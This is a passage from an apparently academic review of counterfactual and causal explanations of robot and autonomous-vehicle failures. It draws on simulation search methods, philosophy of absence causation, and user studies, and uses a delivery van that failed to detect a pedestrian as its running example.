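In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues study a simulated car that uses lidar to steer along a track and crashes into one of several obstacles. They look for a *sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of obstacles that still produces the crash when all the others are removed. Each obstacle has a switch in the causal model that keeps or removes it. Removing an obstacle is a more natural edit than blacking out pixels in a photograph, as similar methods do, because a track with one fewer obstacle is still an ordinary track.

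Two conditions adapt the theory to a moving system. First, an obstacle can be part of an explanation only if the car observed it, since an unobserved obstacle further along the track cannot have influenced the crash. Second, the obstacles in the explanation must cause the same kind of crash as the one being explained, which in the example means a collision with the same obstacle. Otherwise, the method could explain one crash with a set of obstacles that causes a different one.

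Trying every subset takes much more computation as the number of obstacles grows. The researchers therefore run some random removals first and use them to estimate each obstacle's *degree of responsibility*. This is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set containing that obstacle whose removal changes the outcome. An obstacle scores 1 if removing it alone changes the outcome, and 1/2 if one other obstacle must be removed with it. The search then tries the obstacles with the highest scores first.

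One study compared three searches on 32 crashes. With 15 obstacles, the exhaustive search needed a median of 1,152 simulation runs. The guided search needed 399, including 200 preparatory runs, and found explanations just as small, with a median of three obstacles. Skipping its final trimming step cut the total to 207 runs but raised the median explanation to 7.5 obstacles. With only six obstacles, the exhaustive search needed the fewest runs, at 64, so the guidance saves runs only in crowded scenes.

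A sufficient explanation helps engineers reproduce a crash but may not show them how to prevent it. The October paper, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, adds *necessary explanations*, which are minimal sets of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash. In its example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough, but removing both 1 and 3 does. The shut eyes and the fallen picture that hid the lion from Kaspar have the same structure.

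The researchers then generated counterfactuals by moving only the obstacles in a necessary explanation until the car got through. They compared this with random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier method that uses passing and failing runs to learn where to look for a nearby success. Each method had up to 400 simulation runs per crash, on tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles in two simulators.

- **Validity**, the share of crashes for which a method found a change that prevented the failure. In the simpler simulator, LiteRacer, the new method and random search always succeeded, while DeCaF sometimes failed, for instance in 15% of cases in one setting. In the harder one, MetaDrive, no method was perfect, but the new one had the highest rate in every setting.
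- **Distance** between the changed scene and the original. The new method made the smallest changes in almost every setting. On one narrow track with 19 obstacles, the average distance was 0.42, against 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search.
- **Simulation budget.** With 100 runs and 19 obstacles, the new method and DeCaF made changes of similar size. The new method's advantage grew as the budget rose to 400. It took about as long as random search on that narrow track, 8 minutes on average, while DeCaF took 15.

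Random search also succeeded every time in LiteRacer, so the method's main benefit there is that it finds smaller changes. Smaller changes are more useful because a counterfactual that rearranges half the scene explains little about the actual accident.

Both methods can change only the scene, not the car's perception of it, so they cannot distinguish a car that missed an obstacle from one that detected it and steered badly. The October paper also keeps the obstacle that the car hit in place, because removing it would trivially prevent the crash. Applied to the van, the search would leave the woman in the road and might find that the van would have steered around her if a parked lorry had not been there. This could be useful, but it would not show what the van would have done if it had detected her.

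An engineer could adapt the idea by attaching the switches to detections instead of obstacles. The woman would stay in the road in every run, and the switch would control whether the percept contained her. The condition that the car must have observed an obstacle would need a careful definition of "observed", because defining it as "present in the percept" would exclude the woman the van failed to detect.

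*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) also intervenes on the scene, removing each object in turn from a simulated street and measuring how much a learned planner's driving changes. It uses the results to check methods that infer an object's importance from the network's attention weights. An investigator who wants to infer the van's reasons from such weights could run the same check.

### Changing the action or the belief

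Other methods change what the robot did. *Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) explains why a robot failed to stack one cube on another. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro ran 20,000 simulated attempts with random offsets, drop heights and colours, and used the results to learn a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram of which variables affect which, with a probability for each outcome. Their program starts from the failed attempt and changes the variables step by step until the predicted chance of success exceeds 80%.

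In one example, the robot released the cube 1.5 cm off centre from a height of 5 cm, with a predicted 58% chance of success. A slightly lower release raised this to 91%, so the robot explained that it had stacked the cube too high. Moving the cube closer to the centre would also have worked, and the order of the search determined which explanation the robot gave.

The researchers compared the network's predictions with 180 real attempts on each of two robots, without retraining the network. The match between predicted and real success rates was 70% on average, and 72% in a second task in which a robot dropped a ball into a container. These figures don't measure how many explanations were correct. In the stacking task, the largest differences came with the higher drops, where real cubes fell off more often than simulated ones.

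This method cannot intervene on perception either, because its variables describe the action and the objects. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro mention that inaccurate sensors can cause a robot to place its gripper too far to the left. Their program would correctly report that the cube was too far left but would not mention the sensor. The equivalent explanation for the van would be "it braked too late".

Stein's *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* comes closer to perception by changing a robot's estimates of what lies out of view. The robot searches a building for a goal it cannot see. For each unexplored opening, a neural network uses a camera image to estimate the chance that the opening leads to the goal, the cost if it does, and the cost of exploring it and turning back if it doesn't. A planner combines these estimates into an expected cost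 for each option and chooses the lowest. To explain why the robot went left and not right, the program adjusts the network's weights until the planner chooses right. It then reports the changes to the estimates that contribute most to shifting the difference in expected cost between the two. The explanation might be that the robot would have gone right if it had estimated a higher chance that the right-hand corridor led to the goal.

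In 50 of the robot's worst journeys, Stein applied the proposed changes at an early bad decision and let the robot continue. This worked in 43 cases when the program could use all its estimates, and in 37 when it could use only four. The average journey length fell from about 124 to 93 units. Sometimes the program failed to find a change that altered the decision, or proposed an impossible one, such as a negative travel cost. Stein treats impossible values as a reason to reject an explanation.

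Changing the weights also shifts estimates that the explanation leaves out, so it intervenes on more than one variable. The method also assumes the robot perfectly perceives everything in view, so it can change what the robot expects behind a parked lorry but not whether the robot detected a woman in front of the lorry.

Developers can also change the training and rerun it. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) replays a simulated driving agent's training with selected bad experiences, such as leaving the road, removed or neutralised. For 46 of 47 decisions, changing a small group of these experiences, often just one, made the agent choose the alternative in question. This gives what Malle calls a causal history of reasons, rather than a missed cue. The replay is exact only because the agent stores its learned values in a table rather than a neural network.

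### Chance and simulator error

Two simulations of the same drive can end differently because sensor noise, tyre grip and human reactions vary. When Pham Cong and colleagues shifted the camera image by just one pixel, the braking action changed in about 1% of frames.

Some of this chance has already been settled by the accident. Cannizzaro (2025), in *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*, criticises Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's approach because it predicts what usually happens when a variable changes, not what would have happened on that occasion. The alternative has three steps, which Judea Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. The program infers from the record what the chance factors must have been, makes the intervention, and reruns the model with those factors unchanged. The result is the probability

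P(Y with X set to x′ | X was x and Y was y)

Cannizzaro applies this to a robot that stacks blocks. If a tower fell even though the robot had aimed near the centre, the program infers that the placement error was probably large. It can then set the error to zero and check whether the tower would have stood, so bad luck is considered as a possible cause alongside the robot's choice.

The van's log allows the same kind of inference, because the van did brake, from 8 m. If it slowed at 4 m/s² rather than 5, the road was probably slippery, and an investigator should use 4 for the counterfactual too. The stopping distance is then 17.5 m. If the log is too coarse to determine the deceleration, the investigator should try several values.

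| Detection at | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Stops 7.5 m short | Stops 10 m short | Stops 11.7 m short |
| 16 m | Hits her at 3.5 m/s | Stops 1 m short | Stops 2.7 m short |
| 12 m | Hits her at 6.6 m/s | Hits her at 5.5 m/s | Hits her at 4.0 m/s |

The investigator can state the verdicts for 25 m and 12 m without a probability because they do not depend on the braking rate. The verdict for 16 m changes with the rate. If the three rates are equally likely, the van would have had about a two in three chance of avoiding her, so it would be an overstatement to say "it would have stopped".

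Factors that the accident did not reveal, such as the sensor noise in an image without glare, have to vary from one rerun to the next. The number of reruns limits what they can establish, since 100 reruns without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of about 3%. In Pham Cong and colleagues' closed-loop test, 465 simulated drives produced about two preventable collisions with their method and five with the whole image at higher resolution, which is too few collisions to rank the two methods.

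More runs will not correct a systematic error in the simulator. To check for such errors, an investigator can change the tyre model, the glare rendering and the pedestrians' reaction times, or repeat the test in a different simulator. Results can differ considerably between simulators, as they did between LiteRacer and MetaDrive. If the van stops in one simulator and hits the woman in another, the explanation should give both results and the assumption that accounts for the difference.

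## Choosing which missed cue to mention

Simulation can show that several changes would each have prevented the same accident. Suppose engineers rerun the delivery van's drive and confirm that it would have stopped short of the woman if the sun had not dazzled its camera, if the threshold had been 0.3, or if the van had carried a second kind of sensor, such as a lidar. The van would also have stopped if a fallen tree had blocked the road in front of her, but nobody would explain the accident by saying that there was no tree.

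### Too many absences

A missed detection is something that did not happen, and philosophers have long found it hard to say how such absences can cause anything. In *Causing and Nothingness*, Helen Beebee (2004) considers a simple account that in effect applies the but-for test to absences. In her example, Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids, but she stops and they die. On the simple account, her failure to water them is a cause of their death, and most people would agree. But the orchids would also have lived if a stranger on the other side of the world had watered them, so on this account the stranger's failure to do so is a cause too.

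McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, turns this into a dilemma. Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. The obvious difference between the two men is Barry's promise, and it is hard to see how a promise could affect what killed the plant. So either no omissions are causes, or far more of them are than common sense allows.

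David Lewis accepted that omissions cause far more than people mention. On his view Carlos's omission is a cause, but people have good reasons not to mention it, for example because it is irrelevant to the conversation. McGrath answers that Alice, if asked, would deny that Carlos caused the plant's death, and would believe what she said. Conversational manners can more easily explain why she doesn't mention Carlos than why she would believe something that, on Lewis's view, is false.

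Beebee holds that absences cause nothing, because causation relates events and an absence is not an event, but that absences can still explain. "The orchids died because Flora failed to water them" is true, since they would have lived if she had watered them. The same sentence about the stranger is also true, but it is rarely an *adequate* explanation, because what counts as adequate depends on why someone asked. According to Beebee, people mistake an explanation that is no use to them for a false one. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* (2024) replies that philosophers have not yet given good enough reasons for denying that absences can be causes.

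McGrath avoids the dilemma by accepting that norms, such as the duty to keep a promise, can make a causal difference. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) quotes her later formula that an omission o causes an outcome e if and only if both occur and the omitted event is a "normal would-be preventer" of e. Because Barry had promised to water the plant, his watering it would have been a normal way for it to survive. Similarly, detecting a person is a normal way for a van to avoid hitting her, unlike being stopped by a fallen tree.

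### Whether causes can depend on norms

The main objection to the norm view is that it makes causation depend on human standards. Beebee imagines two people who disagree about which side effects a drug company could reasonably have foreseen. On the norm view, they would also have to disagree about whether the company's failure to warn patients caused their illness, even if they agreed on everything the drug did. Another problem is that it may be unclear what is normal. If Flora always stops doing a favour after a month, it may be unclear whether it is abnormal for her to stop watering the orchids after thirty days.

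McGrath believes the objection loses its force once we are clear about the kind of norm involved, which need not be moral. Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, gives the example of an alarm clock that fails to go off and makes its owner late. The clock has violated a norm of proper functioning, and we can see that without making a moral judgement.

In another reply, *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) separates *causal structure*, which covers everything that would follow from any change, from the judgement that picks out a few factors as "the causes". Causal structure contains no norms, but people use norms to decide which counterfactuals are worth considering, and this helps them find a suitable place to intervene. For example, it may be true that a student would have avoided an F if a lion had eaten her teacher, and also if she had drunk less the night before, but only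 the counterfactual about drinking is useful to her.

Hitchcock and Knobe also tested whether people pick norm-breakers only because they want someone to blame. In one of their stories, a machine short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time. The design allows only the black wire to touch it, but one day both do. Participants rated their agreement that each wire's contact caused the short circuit on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black wire. Blame is unlikely to explain the difference, since nobody blames a wire.

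The pattern also holds for omissions. Henne and colleagues described a machine that breaks down because neither Janet nor Kate has oiled it. When Kate was Janet's backup, 92% of participants agreed that Kate's omission caused the breakdown. When nobody expected Kate to oil the machine, 21% agreed. The groups were small, at 37 and 28 people, but the difference is large. Henne and colleagues also report an experiment by Clarke and others in which two drivers collide because neither brakes. People were more willing to call a driver's failure to brake a cause when her light was red than when it was green.

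These results are good evidence about how people choose among causes, but they don't show what causation is, and Beebee could accept all of them. Someone explaining a robot can leave that question open. Whether the van would have stopped with a threshold of 0.3 doesn't depend on anyone's norms. The explainer uses a norm in choosing to mention the threshold rather than the sun, and can say which norm it was.

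### What each counterfactual leaves out

The three counterfactuals about the van direct attention to different things.

| The van would have stopped if... | What this points to | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| the sun had not dazzled its camera | The weather | Nobody |
| the threshold had been 0.3 | A setting | The engineers who chose it |
| it had carried a lidar as well | A purchasing decision | The managers who chose the equipment |

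A company that mentions only the sun presents the accident as bad luck. Its statement is true, but it leaves out that the detector gave the woman a score of 0.35 and that the van had no other sensor to check against. Low sun is common, and the company could have planned for it when it chose the threshold and the sensors.

The statement depends on treating the van's design as normal and the sun as abnormal. Someone who thinks a delivery van ought to cope with low sun will instead see the sun as a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire, and the lack of a second sensor as the cause. People who disagree about what is normal can therefore agree on every counterfactual but disagree about which one to mention.

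The other two counterfactuals also leave things out. A van with a threshold of 0.3 would brake for more shadows too, so preventing this one accident does not make 0.3 the better setting. Mentioning only the lidar can suggest that preventing the accident required more expensive equipment, when a different setting would have prevented it with the same hardware.

The glare was itself a cue, because it should have affected how fast the van drove. None of the three suggests this counterfactual, and an investigator who looks only for ways to make the detector work will miss it. Suppose the van had registered that its camera was dazzled and slowed to 6 m/s. With a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², it would have needed 6.6 m to stop, so it could have avoided the woman even though it did not detect her until she was 8 m away.

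### The smallest change

One common rule is to mention the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) applies this rule to robots that use a *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The work grew out of a household robot whose sensors often failed, for instance by missing an object on a table. If the goal required that object, the planner could find no plan, and the researchers wanted the robot to tell the user why.

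They define an *excuse* as a change to the starting state that would have made a plan possible. The term is technical and has no bearing on blame. They rule out changes to the goal, because giving up on a task does not explain why it was impossible. They also rule out changes to the robot's set of actions, because there are far too many ways to alter it. The change may not simply make the goal true from the start.

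In their example, a robot has to enter a locked room. The key is in a second locked room, and the key to the second room is in the first. Several excuses are possible, and Göbelbecker and colleagues sort them by three standards:

- An **acceptable** excuse contains no unnecessary changes. Moving both keys to where the robot is would work, but moving either one is enough.
- A **good** excuse is one that no deeper change explains. "Had the door been unlocked" is acceptable but not good, because the robot could have unlocked the door itself if it had had the key. (If two excuses explain each other in a circle, both can count as good.)
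- A **perfect** excuse has the lowest total cost of all the good ones, given a cost for each kind of change.

To find an excuse, their program gives the planner extra actions that alter the starting state. The planner can use these only before its first ordinary action, and each carries such a large penalty that it uses as few as possible. The researchers tested the program by deleting facts from standard planning problems. In the delivery problems, a fast search found an excuse in under five seconds each time. A search that guarantees the lowest total penalty failed to finish on the larger ones within 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory.

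An excuse can add an object that the robot has not perceived, whereas Love and colleagues' search can't add a person whom the robot failed to detect. For example, a robot that has missed a cup could report that it would have been able to clear the table if there had been a cup on it. But only someone who can see the cup will recognise this excuse as a sign that the robot's sensing failed.

Excuses explain why a robot could not do something, so the method does not apply directly to the van, which had a plan, carried it out and could have braked at any time. Its standards for excuses are still useful. "Had the confidence been 0.6" would not be a good excuse, because a deeper change, such as removing the glare, would have raised the confidence. The sun, the threshold and the lidar would all remain as possible excuses, since the van could not have changed any of them itself.

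Choosing between those three by size requires a common measure for lowering a threshold by 0.3, raising the sun by ten degrees and fitting a lidar. Göbelbecker and colleagues assign a cost to each kind of change, which is reasonable when the aim is to get a robot working again. After an accident, however, whoever sets the costs also decides which cause the explanation names.

### The most probable change

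Another rule is to mention the change that was most likely to have happened anyway. People often reason this way. Hitchcock and Knobe describe an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people read about a Mr Jones, who dies in a road accident on his way home. Those told that he had left work early tended to think "if only he had left at his regular time", while those told that he had taken an unusual route tended to wish he had taken the regular one. Hitchcock and Knobe defend this habit, arguing that a remedy for unusual conditions is more likely to work again if it restores the usual ones.

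In the van's case, following this rule means mentioning the sun, because the sun does not shine into the camera on most journeys, whereas the threshold is always 0.6 and there is never a lidar. A fault that is present on every journey is never improbable, so anyone who follows the rule will keep blaming the conditions that expose the fault rather than the fault itself.

Beebee makes a similar objection to the idea that an absence is a cause only if the missing event could easily have happened. She considers an owner who ignores his dog's eye disease until the dog goes blind. If he has always neglected the dog, he may have been no more likely than a stranger to take it to the vet, yet people still single him out as the cause. If the idea were right, someone negligent enough would never cause any harm through negligence. Likewise, a company's failure to buy a lidar can be a cause even if the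 company would never have considered buying one.

### What the listener can change

An explanation is more useful if the listener can do something about the cause it names. Kaspar's expert ranking picks out one such cause for the child. But some people who could have prevented an accident shouldn't have had to. The woman could have waited for the van to pass, and other pedestrians could do the same. Saying the accident happened because she didn't wait would make pedestrians responsible for a weakness in the van.

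Hitchcock and Knobe discuss a case with the same structure. A receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one, although only assistants are allowed to. Participants on average agreed that the professor caused the problem (5.2 out of 7) and disagreed that the assistant did (2.8). Asking the assistant to go without would also have prevented the problem, but would have inconvenienced the person who had followed the rule.

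A test based on cost gives a different answer. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cause of a harm is whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Waiting a few seconds costs less than a lidar, so a company could use a crude version of this test to blame the woman. A fairer version would count the cost to every pedestrian on every street. Hitchcock and Knobe note the similarity to their own account but say their criteria have nothing to do with economic cost.

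The rule also gives no answer to some listeners who deserve one, such as the woman's brother, who cannot change the van's settings or sensors.

### What people expected of the system

Norms can exclude both the fallen tree and the pedestrian who might have waited. If the van's specification requires it to detect an adult at 25 m in low sun, the missed detection is the failure to mention, and its source may lie in the threshold or the sensors. This works best when someone wrote the requirement down before the accident. If nobody did, the company can argue afterwards that it hadn't designed the van for low sun, but it then needs to explain why the van was on the road in those conditions.

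A search for broken norms can also miss parts that worked as intended. Vaassen's example is a type of revolver in which pulling the trigger both draws back the hammer and releases the catch that would hold it there. The gun fires because the catch does not block the hammer, which is how the gun normally works. Similarly, the van's threshold rejected a score of 0.35, as the engineers intended. An investigator who looks only for malfunctions will find none in the software and may name the sun as the cause instead.

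In the oil experiment, people called Kate's omission a cause when she was the backup, but mostly not when she had no such duty. If people think about sensors in the same way, they will readily blame a lidar that was fitted and failed, but may not think of one that the company never bought. A company could then attract less criticism for having no backup than for having an unreliable one. This is a guess, because Henne and colleagues studied omissions by people, not sensors.

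### What the questioner has in mind

The remaining rule is to answer the question the person is asking, which means finding the foil, the alternative they have in mind. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he said that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anyone.

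Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, use this example to introduce a study of how people infer foils. They gave 200 participants in the United States 15 short stories. In one, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The questioner might mean why Sally opened it rather than Frank, why she didn't leave it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. One group chose what they thought the questioner meant. The other three groups answered a different question about the same alternatives, and the researchers checked how well their answers matched the first group's choices.

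| Question put to the group | Correlation with the chosen foil |
|---|---|
| What could happen next? (asked before they learned the outcome) | 0.58 |
| Which alternative is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

People's judgements of what could have happened instead, made once they knew the outcome, were therefore the best guide to the foil. This is evidence against the smallest-change rule, which uses similarity alone. But participants had only three alternatives to choose from, and the instructions told them to assume that the questioner knew everything they did. After a robot accident, the questioner usually knows much less than the explainer.

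Besch and Gerstenberg gave four language models the same stories and asked each model for a one-letter answer 50 times per story. They then compared each model's most common answer with the most common human answer.

| Model | Stories in which it matched people |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 |

Random guessing would match about five. The scores may understate what a current system can do, because stronger models have appeared since and the one-letter format gave the tested models no room to reason. Besch and Gerstenberg advise people to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question, which is easy to do in any case. A robot that answers such questions could also ask for the foil.

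An explicit foil often settles which counterfactual about the van to give. If someone asks "Why did it not stop, when it stopped on this street yesterday?", the answer should mention the sun. If they ask "Why did it not stop, when another company's van would have?", it should mention the lidar, if that is how the vans differ. If they ask "Why did it not stop, when the detector had given her a score of 0.35?", it should mention the threshold. This fits Botterill and Lavelle's (2013) proposal in *The Absent Relata Problem* to deal with absences by basing our understanding of causation on contrastive explanation.

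The weakness of this rule is that people can only ask about alternatives they know of. The brother is unlikely to ask about a threshold he has never heard of. If he asks why the van stopped yesterday but not today, "the sun was in its camera" answers him precisely without revealing the design choice.

### One counterfactual for each audience

No single rule works for everyone, so an explainer should find out who can act in response to the accident and give each of them a counterfactual about something they can control.

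| Audience | What they can change | Counterfactual to give them |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet managers | Where and when the vans drive | Had the van met her on this street at midday, the sun would not have dazzled its camera and it would have stopped. |
| Software engineers | The threshold and the rules for speed | Had the threshold been 0.3, the van would have begun to brake at 25 m. |
| Managers who buy equipment | The sensors | Had the van carried a lidar, it would have detected her in time to stop. |
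| Regulators | The tests a van has to pass | Had approval required a braking test in low sun, this van would probably have failed it. |

The engineers also need an estimate of how many more false alarms the lower threshold would cause. The managers need to know that a different setting might have been enough without a lidar. Simulations or track tests should support every row before anyone sends it out.

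The woman and her brother can't change the van, but they can complain, make a claim or press for new rules. The explainer should answer the question they asked, then add at least one counterfactual about something the company decided, even if they didn't know to ask about it. Everyone should be able to see the whole table. A fleet manager who reads only the first row might move the deliveries to midday but leave the threshold as it is, and the van could then miss someone in fog.

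## Wording the explanation and testing whether people understand it

Someone who hears "had the van detected her at 25 m, it would have stopped" has to make assumptions about what a van can detect and what might prevent detection. Most people will base these on their own experience of seeing. An explainer therefore needs to know what listeners assume about a robot's senses and have a way to check what they learned from the explanation.

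### What listeners assume a robot can sense

To predict what a robot will do, people have to work out what it has perceived. Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, call the difficulty of doing this the *perceptual belief problem*. A robot's appearance reveals little about its sensors, which may be better than human senses in some ways and worse in others. In the van's accident, for example, the sun was shining into the camera from behind the woman, so the van was brightly lit from where she stood. She could see it well and had no reason to suspect that it had not detected her.

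Thellman and Ziemke studied the problem with an eye tracker and 155 participants. In their videos, an experimenter draws a curtain in front of the humanoid robot Pepper and moves a ball from one basket to another. Someone then asks where the ball is, and Pepper points to one of the two baskets. Before it points, viewers tend to look at the arm nearer the new basket if they think the robot saw the move, and at the other arm if they think it didn't.

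With a blackout curtain, 11 of 13 recorded looks went to the arm nearer the old basket, so most of these viewers assumed that Pepper, like a human, could not see through the curtain. With a transparent curtain, the looks split four to six, so viewers were unsure whether Pepper could see through it as a human could, although ten looks are too few to rule out a modest tendency either way. It is therefore only partly true that people credit robots with human-like senses.

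The second experiment used baskets that made distinctive sounds, so that a person behind the blackout curtain could have heard where the ball went. The published account of this experiment is inconsistent. In the design, a look at the right arm means that the viewer thinks Pepper heard the move. The results say that all eight recorded looks went to the left arm, yet Thellman and Ziemke conclude that all eight viewers thought Pepper had heard it. Either "left" is a slip or the conclusion is backwards. The rest of the article suggests a slip, but the researchers have made their data available, so this can be checked before relying on the result.

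In the third experiment, viewers from the first experiment watched more of the robot's behaviour. Pepper now acted as if its vision were unlike a person's, pointing to the correct basket despite the blackout curtain or to the wrong one despite the transparent curtain. Viewers predicted correctly 26% of the time on the first trial, 64% on the second, and between 69% and 75% on the next three. Guessing would have given 50%, so the viewers' assumptions initially made their predictions worse than chance, but a single demonstration corrected much of the error.

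This is encouraging for a warehouse worker who sees the same robot every day, but it helps a pedestrian less, because she may meet the van only once. Experience can also mislead her. If she has watched the van stop for people at midday all week, what she has learned is true of midday but will make her too confident when the sun is low.

In the last experiment, one group read a statement about the robot's abilities before each video, for example that it could see through things humans can't. This group predicted correctly in 24 of 38 cases (63%), and a group without the statements did so in 16 of 36 (44%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.106), but detecting a gap of this size with 80% probability would take about 107 independent predictions in each group. The experiment was therefore too small to support Thellman and Ziemke's conclusion that such information may be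 of limited value. In the trial with the blackout curtain, the statement significantly raised the share of correct predictions, by 42 percentage points.

### Purposes, mechanisms and counterfactuals

Gyevnar and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation in *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior*. They showed 54 people short animations of 14 driving scenes and asked them to write about what a blue car did. The prompts included why the car took these actions to reach its goal, which invites a purpose; how the scene influenced the car, which invites a mechanism; and what changes to the scene would make the car act differently, which invites a counterfactual. Another 382 people then rated the answers.

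The raters slightly preferred explanations that gave purposes or mechanisms to counterfactual ones. The estimated advantage was about 0.1 in a model of ratings on a five-point scale. For trust, it was about 0.04, and the data for purposes were also compatible with no effect. How much an answer seemed to refer to the car's goals was a better predictor of its rating, whichever prompt the writer had received.

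The wording of the prompts may account for some of the difference. The counterfactual prompt asked for a different scene, which people can describe without trying to explain anything. One person wrote, "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking", which scored 2.13. Another wrote that without the pedestrians the car could have sped up straight away instead of stopping at the crossing. That answer scored 4.33 and identifies what the car was responding to. Most answers (73%) also contained at least two kinds of explanation.

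None of the 14 scenes involves a sensory failure. In five of them, something blocks the view or hides a hazard, such as bushes beside a motorway slip road or a truck with a child behind it, but the car slows, waits or brakes as it should. The preference for purposes therefore comes from scenes in which the car's behaviour served a purpose, unlike the van's failure to brake.

In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck asked 468 people how useful they found explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. Some explanations gave the robot's goal, some gave a belief (it prepared a meal because "it was close to a usual mealtime"), some gave both, and some only restated the action. People rated explanations that gave both most useful. For the van, such an explanation might be "it was driving to its next delivery, and it had not detected anyone ahead". This is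 safer than giving the goal alone because it corrects the idea that the van knew about the woman. But Kopecka and colleagues did not test whether people could use what they had read.

### Why the studies of counterfactuals disagree

Love and colleagues ran such a test with the robot that greets visitors in the entrance hall, for 32 hours over four days. When a visitor walked up, the robot's tablet showed a picture of its latest decision, with each detected person labelled. A third of the 92 visitors read only a description, such as "I tried to get Person A to talk to me". Another third also read the reason, for instance that Person A was looking at the robot. The rest read the description, the reason and a counterfactual, such as that the robot would have tried Person B if Person A had not been looking.

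Each visitor then predicted what the robot would do if someone called Bob were also there. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. The average score was 0.06 with only a description, 0.23 with a reason, and 0.03 with a reason and a counterfactual. Love and colleagues report that reasons improved prediction significantly and that adding a counterfactual removed the benefit.

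This result is a reason to test added counterfactuals before using them, but it doesn't establish that they do harm. Individual scores varied so much (with a standard deviation of about 0.9 in each group) that a simple comparison of the averages would not show a significant difference between any two groups of 30. The significant differences come from the researchers' regression models.

Love and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual might do harm by making the explanation longer or by giving a false impression of what the robot wants. A visitor who reads that the robot would have addressed Person C if Person C had been more interested may conclude that it preferred Person C and settled for someone else. In *Fostering human-robot mutual understanding by explaining the internal beliefs*, Love favours length as the cause and plans further studies to find out.

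Celar and Byrne (2023) reached a more favourable view of counterfactuals in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*. Their participants saw 16 decisions by an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, or by a fictional app that judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. One group read a counterfactual explanation with each decision, such as that a man would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Another group read the same content worded with "because", such as that he was under the limit because he had drunk on a full stomach.

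In the first experiment, the 177 participants rated the counterfactuals as more helpful. They then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases, and the two groups did equally well. On average, they were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. The study found that counterfactuals gave no advantage in prediction, although Gyevnar and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do.

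In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that each new case was their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often than those who had read "because" explanations. The advantage came from cases with a good outcome, such as being under the limit. When the outcome was bad, people who had read "because" explanations did better. Celar and Byrne suggest that people learn more from an explanation that explicitly mentions the bad outcome, whether it happened or was only possible.

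| Study | What the researchers compared | Ratings | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and colleagues | Answers to three different prompts | Purposes and mechanisms slightly ahead | Not tested |
| Love and colleagues | A description, a reason, and a reason with a counterfactual | Not collected | Reason ahead; the counterfactual removed the gain |
| Celar and Byrne | The same content with "if" and with "because" | "If" ahead | No difference |

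The findings conflict much less when ratings and predictions are considered separately. Neither study that measured prediction found that counterfactuals improved it. The studies also used counterfactuals differently. Celar and Byrne replaced one short sentence with another and gave people 16 examples to learn from, whereas Love and colleagues added a second sentence to a single example. The two sets of ratings differ too, perhaps because Celar and Byrne wrote their own counterfactuals to explain a decision, while Gyevnar and colleagues used what people wrote when asked to change a scene.

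This modestly supports explaining an accident with "because" first and giving the counterfactual only if someone asks why something else didn't happen. "The van hit her because low sun dazzled its camera" mentions the bad outcome, the collision, while "it would have stopped if the sun had been higher" mentions the good outcome that didn't happen. However, an alcohol app is very different from a road accident, so the finding may not apply.

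Celar and Byrne also ran two experiments with apps that were always wrong, and in these counterfactuals had no advantage in ratings, predictions or decisions. People predicted the faulty alcohol app's decisions correctly only 42% of the time, because they expected it to decide sensibly. Pedestrians might make the same mistake about a van with a known fault. But the explanations in these experiments were as wrong as the decisions, so the results do not show how people respond to a true explanation of a mistake.

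### Explaining real failures

The studies closest to a missed cue show people a robot that fails and ask them what went wrong. For Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, the robot was a simulated one that had to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons, one of which was that another object hid the one it needed. Participants had to identify the cause and choose a remedy, with one of five kinds of help:

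- no explanation
- the failed action: the robot "could not find the object"
- the failed action and its context: it could not find the object "because the object is hidden from view"
- the failed action and the last thing the robot had done successfully
- all three pieces of information

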